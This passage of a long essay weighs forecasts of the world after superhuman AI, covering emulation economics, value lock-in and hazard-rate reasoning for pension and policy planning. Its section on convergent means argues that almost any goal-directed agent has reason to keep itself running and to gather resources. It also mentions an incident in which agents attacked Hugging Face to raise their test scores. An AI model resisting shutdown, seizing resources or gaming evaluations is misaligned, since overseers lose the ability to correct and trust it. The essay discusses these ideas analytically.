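A forecast of the world after the arrival of superhuman intelligence can be based on things that new inventions don't change, such as the laws of physics, the pressure of competition, the goals of whoever holds power, or the ability of an institution to last. It doesn't have to list the inventions themselves. These forecasts differ greatly in how informative they are and how likely they are to be right.

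### Things that no inventor can do

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who contributed to Hanson's 1998 discussion, thought that predicting something means only giving some possibilities a higher probability than others. Nobody knew that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 American election, but the evidence beforehand made it very likely. By this standard, anyone who can rule out some futures has predicted something about the world after the change. Nielsen looked for futures that could be ruled out no matter how clever the inventors are.

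One prediction comes from special relativity. If the theory is right, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Physicists have never seen either happen and have good reasons to think both are impossible. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a government on Earth that sent an order there would wait more than eight years for a reply. Across the Milky Way, the wait would be around 200,000 years. No ruler, human or machine, will be able to run a galaxy from one capital by reacting to events as they happen.

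Another is the no-cloning theorem, which two groups of physicists found in 1982. It rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two, written here as 0 + 1 (leaving out some constants). Suppose a device copies both plain states correctly:

0 → 00 and 1 → 11

In quantum mechanics, a device acts on each part of a combination separately, so it must turn 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. But two separate copies of 0 + 1 would be

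(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11

The two results differ, so the device fails. Ordinary computer files are not affected, and AI systems can copy themselves freely. The proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen inferred that present theories may already imply further limits on future technology that no one has worked out yet.

Some limits also come from mathematics. Nielsen's example is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge logic circuit from a short recipe for building it. Adding one symbol to the recipe can double the size of the circuit. If the work doubles as well, a recipe of 300 symbols takes about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can avoid this kind of growth in the hardest cases. The same claim about quantum computers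 was widely believed but unproved in 1998, although Nielsen wrote that the proof covered them too.

This assumes that the theories are correct, and physicists might one day replace relativity. I would still trust these forecasts more than any others about the aftermath, but they leave a lot open. The laws of physics are compatible with democracy, dictatorship and human extinction, and they don't determine labour's share of income. Nielsen was unsure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, since forecasters do badly at that even for the societies they live in.

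### What competition selects

Economists can predict some things about institutions because competition changes behaviour whatever most people want. When many firms or workers compete, those with cheap methods gradually replace those with expensive ones, until the cheap methods are everywhere. A forecaster then needs to know which methods are cheap, which is often easier to find out than what everyone wants.

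*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to the aftermath. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. This emulation, or "em", thinks and behaves much like the person it came from. Hanson expected ems to arrive within perhaps a century, and before anyone had built human-level AI by other means. He applies standard results from economics and other sciences to the em world, topic by topic. He chooses the outcome that looks most likely or, when several look about equally likely, tends to choose the one that is easiest to analyse.

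His prediction about wages follows from copying. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can find one excellent programmer and make a thousand copies. As long as the wage is higher than the cost of running a copy, someone can profit by making another, so wages fall until they roughly equal the cost of the hardware. People can't earn more than that for the same work, so they live on their investments instead.

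Other predictions assume that ems have human minds. Mental fatigue lowers a worker's performance by about 0.1 percent a minute, and rest restores about 1 percent a minute, so ten minutes of work require one minute of rest. People also need a break every hour or two. Hanson concludes that many em jobs will last about an hour, after which the employer can delete or retire the copy that did the work.

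He also expects the economy to double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. He bases this partly on his earlier extrapolation from farming and industry, and partly on how fast machines can make more machines. Some 3D printers can print half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

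Hanson puts the chance that his exact scenario comes true at well under one in a thousand. Any scenario this detailed is improbable, since even 20 independent predictions that are each 80 percent likely have only a 1 percent chance of all being right. Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* mentions the danger that added details make a story more convincing while making it less probable. Hanson answers that the scenario can be a useful guide to similar ones. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent overall.

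The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, objects that employers would copy the most docile and hard-working people they could find, so findings about ordinary humans would be a poor guide. On Econlib, he estimated that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong in that case. Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, that workers have always varied in such ways. Men in America, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. But those men were ordinary members of their societies, whereas Hanson's employers could choose a few hundred people out of billions.

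Scott Alexander takes the objection further in a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*. He expects competition to strip ems of every human trait that doesn't help them work, until they no longer fall in love. Hanson answers that people absorbed in their work are still human and their lives still have value. Even if he is right, Alexander's point is a serious problem for the forecasts, because Hanson's wage predictions assume strong competition and nearly all his other predictions assume that ems keep human psychology. The stronger the competition, the less of that psychology may survive.

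Competition also doesn't always produce efficient institutions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), also by Alexander, recalls that the engineer John Watkins predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient. English speakers kept them because changing an awkward convention can be more trouble than it is worth. Hanson cites Watkins as a successful forecaster, but Alexander counts only 8 of Watkins's 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. Alexander also notes that the ems make decisions with prediction markets, which Hanson helped to invent and has promoted for decades.

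Caplan thinks that zoning laws, scarce resources and countless other bottlenecks would prevent the economy from doubling monthly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled its present growth rate. Hanson replies that one could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame those obstacles. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that growth can never speed up greatly, but a weaker defence of a one-month doubling time, because the printer calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and building permits that new factories need.

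The AI systems of 2026 are trained networks, so the scanned brains on which the book is based now look unlikely to arrive first. Its predictions about tired minds and hour-long jobs don't apply to trained networks, but its argument about wages does, because it depends only on employers being able to copy workers cheaply. Sandberg also considers the book's economic core sound for both AI and ems. If the wage argument is right, the pension trustees' model fails as described at the start, with output growing while taxable human pay collapses.

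Whether people could live on their investments is much less certain. Hanson offers it as a reasonable hope. Ems would depend on the same laws and banks as humans, and robbing humans might endanger everyone's property. Caplan points out that fast ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance that it happened within the year would be

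1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39 percent

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers responds to a similar proposal of Hanson's, that people could treat machines as a younger generation and bind them by contract. Chalmers objects that superhuman machines, unlike younger people, would be vastly more powerful than their elders. They might want nothing that humans could offer and have little reason to respect human law. He concludes that evidence from human institutions applies only if the machines' values and motives are close enough to ours. Hanson thinks the age of em may last only a year or two of ordinary time, and says he can tell us little about what comes after it.

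### What the powerful want

In 1998 Bostrom proposed basing predictions on values. He argued that because people will build the first superintelligence, they should be able to influence its values, and that it can then use its advanced technology to make the world fit them. He concluded that the future may contain a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each value that influential people are likely to hold when the superintelligence is built. Once events are on a track, they lead to the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible.

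If this track hypothesis is correct, a forecaster could study the companies and governments most likely to build superintelligence, list what they value, and give each value a probability, instead of trying to imagine the technology itself. Even then, as noted in the previous section, it may be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would best serve a given value.

Bostrom assumed that the builders make no serious mistake. He joked that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, but that nobody would want to build one like that. Developers today don't write their systems' goals directly, so a mistake is a real possibility. If the chance of a mistake is one in three, a complete list of human values covers only two thirds of the probability, and the rest is spread over goals that nobody chose. The hypothesis also assumes that the builder has a definite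 value to maximise. A company's founders, staff, shareholders and government may want different things, and if they settle on a compromise that they keep renegotiating, events have no final state to approach.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an argument that doesn't require knowing an agent's goal, and Bostrom developed it a few years later. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that stays in operation, has plenty of energy and computing power, and keeps its current goal. Agents with very different goals should therefore seek similar means. This argument can be used to defend Bostrom's 1998 prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, since nearly any large project can use more matter and energy.

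Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, there is a 90% chance that it has a reason to stay on.

The philosopher William MacAskill applies the same reasoning to people in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that staying in power helps people promote their values, whatever those values are, and stop rivals from promoting theirs.

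The calculation assumes that all goals are equally likely, but developers don't choose goals at random. They can try to train a system to accept being switched off. Many goals are also modest. A machine whose only goal is to translate one letter correctly has little use for another power station. Seizing resources can also be difficult or risky, and an agent with strong rivals may do better by trading. The attack on Hugging Face fits the argument, since the agents' only goal was better test scores, but it is only one case.

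I find the argument persuasive for agents with ambitious, open-ended goals and the power to pursue them, but even for those agents it predicts only the early steps. A machine that gathers energy to protect people might look the same for a long time as one that gathers it with no concern for people, though the difference would matter enormously to those living near these machines.

### What might last

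*AGI and Lock-in*, an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an agent that protects its own goals could also make the world around it stop changing. It defines lock-in by what an observer could know. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. The feature can still change within that narrower range.

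MacAskill retells their main example. A government that dominates the world wants its constitution to last for ever, so it does the following:

- It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
- It gives that system control of the police and the army, which by then consist of machines.
- It stores copies of the system in many places.
- It regularly starts up an original copy to check that the working versions have not drifted from their purpose.

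Human founders can't do the last of these, which MacAskill compares to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever judges disagree about the American constitution.

The third step can make accidental loss extremely unlikely. Suppose each of ten copies has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in any century, and lost copies are replaced from the survivors. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But some dangers, such as a war or a shared flaw, threaten every copy at once. If the chance of such an event is one in a thousand per century, the system lasts about 100,000 years on average, however many copies there are. How long lock-in would last therefore depends mostly on these shared dangers.

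MacAskill describes several other ways for change to stop. A ruler like Stalin could live indefinitely and staff his government with copies of himself. People could design the next generation to agree with them. Inventions could stop upsetting the balance of power once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything useful. Change could also stop without a single ruler if territory is much easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill thinks may be true of star systems. Whoever reached a star first could then keep it.

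He also argues that a regime could begin with a weak hold on power and strengthen it over time. A government that is secure for ten years might use those years to secure itself for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. In the table, this risk is assumed to be 10 percent in the first ten years.

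| Time since the start | Still in power if the risk is 10% in every period | Still in power if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 90% |
| 70 years | 73% | 83% |
| 10,230 years | 35% | 81% |
| About 10 million years | 12% | 81% |

With a constant risk per period, the regime eventually falls, although it may last for thousands of years. If the risk keeps halving, there is an 81 percent chance that it never falls.

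If lock-in is possible, the world long after the change could be easier to predict than the change itself. MacAskill compares this to a roulette wheel. You can't predict where the ball will be in two seconds while the wheel is spinning, but you know it will eventually settle in one slot and stay there. Forecasts normally get worse the further ahead they go, but after lock-in, the locked features would be about as predictable a thousand years ahead as ten. Such a world would also come close to meeting Popper's conditions for long-range prediction.

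This helps people today less than it will help people who know which outcome occurred. Suppose two coalitions have equal chances of winning control and keeping it. A forecaster in 2026 can then give each only a 50 percent chance of ruling in the year 3000, but could do no better for 2100. MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future (how widely possible futures differ in how good they are) by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Typical error is the square root of variance, so on his estimate it would shrink by only about 18 percent.

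Hanson criticises the idea in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book. He points out that something can survive indefinitely without keeping its values. Cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing it, and it stops working properly as everything around it changes. Immortality also doesn't give anyone control of the world, since immortal beings could keep competing with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI system to leap far ahead of everyone else, which Hanson doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would probably have to compete with alien civilisations in about a billion years.

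The examples of cities and firms are weaker evidence against lock-in than they first appear, because none of those institutions could consult an exact copy of its founders. If star systems can be defended, lock-in could also happen without a single ruler. Hanson's doubts about stable values are harder to answer. A guardian that never learned would fall behind its rivals, while one that kept learning might come to read its constitution differently. An original copy could check the new version only if it could understand a mind more advanced than its own. There is plenty of historical evidence that rulers want to entrench themselves, including the purges MacAskill lists, from the medieval crusade against the Cathars to Pol Pot's Cambodia, but much less evidence that they can succeed for long.

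Some supporters of the idea are cautious about it too. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* is part of a series arguing that this century may decide the long-run future. The post names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that case and calls the series' main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Comparing the forecasts

The confidence ratings below are my own rough judgements. Except in the first row, they apply only if the assumption holds.

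| Basis of the forecast | What it predicts | Main assumption | Detail | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and mathematics | Nobody signals faster than light or copies unknown quantum states | Present theories are correct | Very low | Very high |
| Competition | Wages fall towards the cost of running a copy | Many agents compete, and the law lets them | Moderate | Fairly high |
| Competition among emulated humans | Hour-long jobs, monthly doubling, prediction markets | Ems come first and stay humanlike | Very high | Low |
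| Builders' values | The world settles into one of a few final states | Builders make no mistake, and one goal prevails | Moderate | Low |
| Convergent means | Powerful agents gather resources and protect their goals | Their goals are ambitious and open-ended | Low | Fairly high |
| Lock-in | Some values or institutions last for a very long time | Their guardians stay loyal, and no outsider overthrows them | Low until it happens, then high | Moderate |

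Forecasters can't combine all these predictions, because some rest on opposite assumptions. Wages fall to the cost of a copy only if employers are free to compete, while Bostrom's tracks require one goal to prevail over the others. A ruler without rivals could pay people whatever it liked. For the pension trustees, competition would mean that taxes on human pay bring in very little, although there would be enormous wealth elsewhere to tax if governments could still reach it. Under a single ruler, pensions would depend on what the ruler wanted. Lock-in could happen in either case, since a stable balance among well-defended rivals could last as long as a single empire. The outcome would probably be decided during the transition, when forecasts are least reliable.

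## How should a planner treat a date that cannot be fixed?

There are good methods for handling an unknown date. Life insurers don't know when any one customer will die, but they stay in business by working with the chance of death in each year. A planner could use a similar approach if they knew what the world would be like after current models fail and were unsure only about when that will happen, but nobody is in this position.

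### The hazard rate

The equivalent number here is the hazard rate, the chance that the change comes in a given year if it has not come before. If the hazard rate is always h, the chance that current models still hold after t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

Some plans are useful only while current models hold. If those models have a 5 percent chance of failing each year, such a plan keeps 36 percent of its expected value at 20 years and 8 percent at 50. Someone who was sure of that rate could almost ignore the 2070s when making such plans.

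Forecasters disagree far too much for anyone to be sure of it. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. It is tempting to average the two and use 5.5 percent, which leaves about 6 percent of the value at 50 years. But the planner will live with one rate or the other, so the correct method is to average the two chances that the models survive:

½ × 0.99⁵⁰ + ½ × 0.90⁵⁰ = 0.305

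About 30 percent of the value remains, five times as much, as if the rate were only about 2.3 percent.

| Years ahead | Value left if the rate is 1% | If it is 10% | Even odds of each | If it is certainly 5.5% | Single rate that matches the even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% | 62.7% | 56.8% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 12.2% | 47.0% | 32.3% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
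| 100 | 36.6% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The matching rate falls because each year that current models continue to hold is evidence for the low rate. If they still hold in 20 years, there is an 87 percent chance that the low rate is the true one, and after 50 years the chance is over 99 percent. The low rate is therefore the true one in nearly all the futures where a 50-year plan succeeds.

The economist Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the same result for interest rates. An interest rate shrinks the present value of a distant payment just as a hazard rate shrinks the chance that a plan pays. Weitzman was thinking of measures against climate change, whose benefits may arrive centuries later, when nobody knows what the rate will be. If each possible rate r has a probability p, the effective rate at time t is a weighted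 average of the possible rates, and each rate's weight is proportional to

p × e^(−r × t)

A high rate shrinks its own weight as t grows, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest one possible.

Economists argued about this for years because a different calculation gives the opposite answer. Suppose the interest rate for the next century will be either 1 or 5 percent. A dollar due in 100 years is worth either 37 cents or less than 1 cent today. The average is 19 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 percent. But a dollar invested today will grow to either $2.70 or $131.50, and the average of $67 corresponds to 4.3 percent. Freeman (2010) sided with Weitzman. He proved that the second method can lead a planner to reject projects that would make people better off, because it ignores their wish to spread consumption evenly over time. The dispute doesn't apply to hazard rates, because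 the chance that current models still hold in 2076 is a probability, and there is only one correct way to average probabilities over cases.

The weight a planner should give the long run depends on how likely the slow case is. If the 1 percent rate has a 5 percent chance of being right, rather than an even chance, only 3.5 percent of the value remains at 50 years.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, each should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, both early and late. His own median for transformative AI is 2038. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. He gives a 10 percent chance that it comes within 3 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 100. Reaching even odds in 12 years corresponds to a hazard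 rate of 5.6 percent a year, but a 10 percent chance of no change after a century corresponds to only 2.3 percent a year. His forecast therefore behaves much like the even-odds example.

The hazard can also rise before it falls. Ord calculates that a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo implied a 28 percent chance of the change during the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later still. If nothing has happened by January 2029, the chance for the following four years is 35 of the remaining 72 percentage points, or 49 percent. If nothing has happened by 2033, the chance for the next four years drops to 35 percent.

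### Plans that need the models and plans that don't

A high hazard rate is a problem only for plans that depend on current models. The figures below use the even-odds example and cover the next 50 years.

| Plan | When it is useful | Chance that it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| A pension paid from a tax on wages | Only if current models still hold | 30.5% |
| Five years of research on managing the transition | Only if the models fail after the research is finished | 46.6% |
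| Emergency capacity, such as spare hospital beds and food stocks | Either way | Close to 100% |

The models have a 69.5 percent chance of failing at some point. The figure for research is lower because preparation has to be finished before the models fail, and there is a 23 percent chance that they fail in the first five years, before the results are ready.

A planner still has to multiply these chances that a plan will be useful by how useful it would be. Ignoring interest, a project that costs $1 billion and pays off only if the models hold in 50 years is worthwhile if it would then return more than $3.3 billion. If the hazard were exactly 5.5 percent, the project would have to return $17 billion.

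Saving for retirement is harder to classify. Economists generally advise people to save so that their spending stays fairly steady through life, with something extra in case of bad luck. The aim is to have money when it will be worth most to them. In the even-odds example, a 35-year-old who plans to retire at 67 has a 38 percent chance of retiring while current models hold. If the models have failed, everyone may be so rich that the savings hardly matter. Or wages may have collapsed while the owners of capital did well, in which case each dollar saved could be worth, say, three times as much to its owner as in an ordinary retirement.

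If those two outcomes are equally likely, the average value of a dollar saved is 0.38 × 1 + 0.31 × 0 + 0.31 × 3, or 1.31 times its value in an ordinary retirement, so the saver should save more than usual. If the chance of collapsing wages is only 10 percent, the average falls to 0.68 and the saver should save less. The same conflict makes interest rates hard to read as a forecast. What follows the date matters more here than the date itself. The form of the savings also matters, since a claim on future payroll taxes would shrink along with wages while shares in companies might not.

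### Preparing for early or late dates

A planner with a range of possible dates still has to decide which to prepare for first. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes how likely each date is from how much good the work would do if that date turned out to be right, which it calls leverage. It considers the full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are most useful for 2027. Outreach to students, or support for politicians now running for junior offices, would help only if automation came at one of the later dates.

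An example in the newsletter Multiplier shows how much leverage can matter. Someone who wants to influence AI policy can start work in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that makes them 40 percent more effective until the end of 2036. If they plan around a single date, the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equals five years at 1.4 times the effect.

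The post then replaces the single date with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made. The table sets the score without the degree at 100.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Score with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimates | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 103 |
| The same, adjusted for leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 74 |

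The adjustment assumes that work in the first period does three times as much good as work between 2029 and 2036, and that work in the last period does a third as much. It turns a slight advantage for the degree into a large disadvantage. The post's author admits that these multipliers, which come from a survey about a slightly different question, could be quite wrong. But the degree stops being worthwhile even if early work does only slightly more than 1.2 times as much good as work between 2029 and 2036. Moving 3 percentage points from the last period to the first has the same effect, and that is a small revision by the standards of forecasters in 2026.

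There are good reasons to think early work does more good. Few people are doing it now, whereas governments will probably be much more attentive by 2040. People preparing for a change in 2028 also know which companies and leaders they will deal with. If the change comes late, they will have time to revise their plans. In the even-odds example, ten uneventful years would raise the chance of a low hazard from 50 to 72 percent, and the chance that current models last another 50 years from 30 to 44 percent. A planner who had prepared for an early date could then turn to longer projects, although it would have been better to start some of those sooner.

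Ord agrees that governments should do more to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI, but worries that people who already work on AI risk focus on it too much. Many of the most valuable projects take years to have an effect. Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to charity, now has more than 10,000 members. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so the book would keep 80 percent of its expected value.

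Preparing only for early dates can also damage people's credibility. If the hazard is a constant 10 percent a year, the most likely single year is always the coming one, so a forecaster who names the most likely year will be wrong nine times out of ten. Ord expects something like this when 2027 passes, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. If people stop listening to warnings in 2028, those giving them will be less able to help in 2035. Ord therefore advises against tying plans too closely to today's companies and politicians.

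Donors face a version of this choice when they decide whether to give now or invest the money and give later. A fund that earns 7 percent a year grows to 3.9 times its size in 20 years. In the even-odds example, there is a 47 percent chance that the change has not come by then, so the fund's expected value is 1.8 times what it is today. Waiting is therefore better unless a dollar given today does more than 1.8 times as much good as a dollar given in 20 years. This calculation treats money left unspent when the change comes as wasted, which may be too pessimistic if donors notice the change coming.

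Forethought concludes that people who can already do useful research or policy work should probably concentrate on the nearest dates if they want to stop AI systems from taking over, while donors may do more good by preparing for the 2030s. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively before 2027, and in the 2030s donors might be able to pay AI systems to do much of the research. Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50 percent better if the change came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because an early, fast change is more likely to leave a few people in control. On those figures, cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought presents these rough judgements in a research note and has limited confidence in them.

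In an August interview with the podcaster Wiblin, Ord recommended that individuals specialise while the community as a whole covers the range of dates. If each doubling of the number of people working on a case brings the same extra benefit, the best split is in proportion to each case's probability multiplied by its leverage. Ord puts the chance of a change within five years at one in five, so if leverage is equal, 20 percent of people should prepare for the early case. If early work does three times as much good, the ratio becomes 60 to 80 and the early share rises to 43 percent, which still leaves most people working on later dates.

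### The value of waiting

A planner who is unsure of the date may prefer to wait. Suppose a city can build a commuter railway for $10 billion. The line would bring $3 billion in benefits over its first ten years and $13 billion after that, but the later benefits depend on people still travelling to work. The hazard rate is 5 percent a year, so there is a 60 percent chance that people will still be commuting after ten years. For simplicity, assume that the first decade's benefits are safe, and ignore interest and any risk after year ten.

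- If the city builds now, it can expect 3 + 0.6 × 13 − 10 = $0.8 billion.
- If it waits ten years and builds only if people still commute, it can expect 0.6 × (13 − 10) = $1.8 billion.

Building now looks worthwhile on its own, but waiting is worth $1 billion more because the city avoids spending $10 billion on an empty railway. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

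All of that benefit comes from what the city learns. If it still couldn't tell after ten years whether commuting would last, it would expect to lose $2.2 billion by building then. So if it waited, it would never build, and building now would be the better choice. Signs that arrive late or that people can't agree on therefore reduce the value of waiting as well as the time to react.

Waiting also helps only if the city can still act on what it learns. It can build a railway after learning that commuters are there to stay, but it can't prepare for a transition that has already happened. Ord likewise warns governments against waiting for certainty about AI, because he thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the change is already happening, when only the crudest responses will be left. Waiting therefore suits expensive projects that depend on current models, but it is usually a mistake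 for preparations that only help if those models fail.

### What official projections assume

Government forecasters publish projections for dates well beyond most forecasts of transformative AI. The CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the American economy will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. According to AEI, an American think tank, that forecast includes 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth from AI, while the Trump administration expects total growth of 3.0 percent. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports that the CBO expects AI to make output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be, and lists AI's contribution among the main uncertainties.

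The difference between the two growth rates would matter a good deal to the budget. The CBO projects that federal debt will reach 120 percent of a year's output in 2036. If the economy grew by 3.0 percent a year for ten years instead of 1.8, output would be 12 percent higher and the same debt would be about 107 percent of output, before counting any extra tax revenue. By 2056, the CBO projects that debt will reach 175 percent of output, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*.

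The data so far support the small allowance for AI. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appears small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. These findings are a good basis for forecasting 2027 but a much weaker one for forecasting 2056, because a hazard rate of 5 percent is compatible with an uneventful record so far.

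*Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, looks even further ahead, projecting the public finances for 50 years. It assumes that productivity will grow by an average of 1.4 percent a year, including a gradually increasing contribution from AI, and cites estimates of that contribution from under 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year. In its more optimistic scenario, productivity grows about as fast as it did in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and output in 2075 is 17 percent above the baseline. In the pessimistic scenario, the slow growth since 2009 continues, and output is 35 percent below the baseline. Both scenarios are based on past periods of British growth, so neither includes an unprecedented change.

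In a separate calculation, however, the OBR does allow for a structural break. It supposes that AI gradually halves the share of national income that goes to wages and salaries, from 40 to 20 percent, while total output stays on its baseline path. The average tax rate is 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits, so moving 20 percent of national income from one to the other costs the government

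20% × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8 percent of national income

This is about a tenth of total tax revenue. A pension that relied entirely on a payroll tax would lose half its income in the same scenario. Paying pensions from general taxation would therefore protect them much better against a fall in wages, if the government could still tax profits. The OBR warns that some of the gains might go abroad or be hard to tax.

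The OBR changes growth in one scenario and labour's share of income in another, so it doesn't show what would happen if both changed together. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine US scenarios that combine faster productivity growth with greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for capital. The possible responses they consider include changes to how capital is taxed and owned.

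The OBR also argues that uncertainty about the future is no reason for governments to put off difficult decisions. To keep debt at 95 percent of national income in its baseline, Britain would have to improve its budget balance, before interest, by 3.8 percent of national income from 2031. If it waited until the early 2050s, the improvement would have to be 8 percent. Waiting would help only if the change that made current models fail also made the debt easier to pay. This is true even for a minister who believes the models have a 5 percent chance of failing each year, and so only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years. If AI halves labour's share of national income without raising output, the lost tax revenue alone is as large as the improvement that the minister put off.

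These official baselines reasonably describe what will happen if current models hold. In the even-odds example, the chance that the models hold is about 47 percent over 20 years and 30 percent over 50 years. Neither the CBO nor the OBR gives this kind of probability with its baseline, so a pension trustee who uses a baseline has to supply the probability.

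## How can anyone plan for a world that cannot be described in advance?

A trustee who estimates how likely current models are to fail still has to decide what to prepare for if they do. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that people who could know nothing about the aftermath would have no reason to try to bring about a good one.

Steering, however, only requires knowing which of two actions makes a good outcome more likely. Suppose a government values a good outcome at $1 trillion more than a bad one, and a research programme would raise the chance of the good one from 50 to 51 percent. The programme is worth $10 billion, even if nobody can describe either outcome in detail. Similarly, parents teach a child to read without knowing what jobs will exist when the child grows up.

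Bostrom's point is therefore a problem only for planners who can't tell which direction their actions push. Philosophers and economists disagree about how often this happens and what people should do when it does.

### Does ignorance favour going ahead?

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, observes that nobody who saw the first printing presses knew what changes they would bring. He thinks people are just as bad at predicting AI's effects beyond the short term. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments about the future, which he says drift towards pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than how all the parts of a working society will fit together.

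Cowen adds that Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, with little radical technological change and few threats to their country's dominance, and he expects it to end whatever they decide about AI. He thinks they may as well gain something from the upheaval, so he wants to "take the plunge" with AI. He still supports research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it.

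Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is arguing that because nobody can predict how a situation will go, it will be fine. Alexander could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considered several possible readings.

Cowen might mean that no invention has ever killed everyone, so people should assume that AI won't either unless they have strong evidence. Alexander answers that the estimated risk depends on which past cases one counts. None of roughly a hundred major inventions since farming began killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times an early human species produced a more intelligent successor, and by Alexander's count the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

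Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of very many possible outcomes. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Its crew could be scientists, missionaries or uranium traders, or they could be long dead. Someone who listed 99 such stories besides an attack could put the chance of an attack at 1 percent. But that number depends on how many stories they think up, and they have no reason to think the stories are equally likely. People also can't treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Early in the Covid pandemic, doctors told people there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet done a study.

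Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety. Cowen is also right about standing still, because planners have to compare going ahead with the real alternatives, and none of those keeps the world as it was. But that comparison requires forecasts. Cowen expects AI's good effects to outweigh the bad considerably, and thinks it matters a great deal that America leads in AI. If nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects, he can't know those things either.

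Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to give a probability of 50 percent to any statement one knows nothing about. As with the list of stories, the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone who asks whether the aliens will attack gets a 50 percent chance of attack, while someone who asks whether they will attack, trade or fly past gets 33 percent.

### Cluelessness about long-run effects

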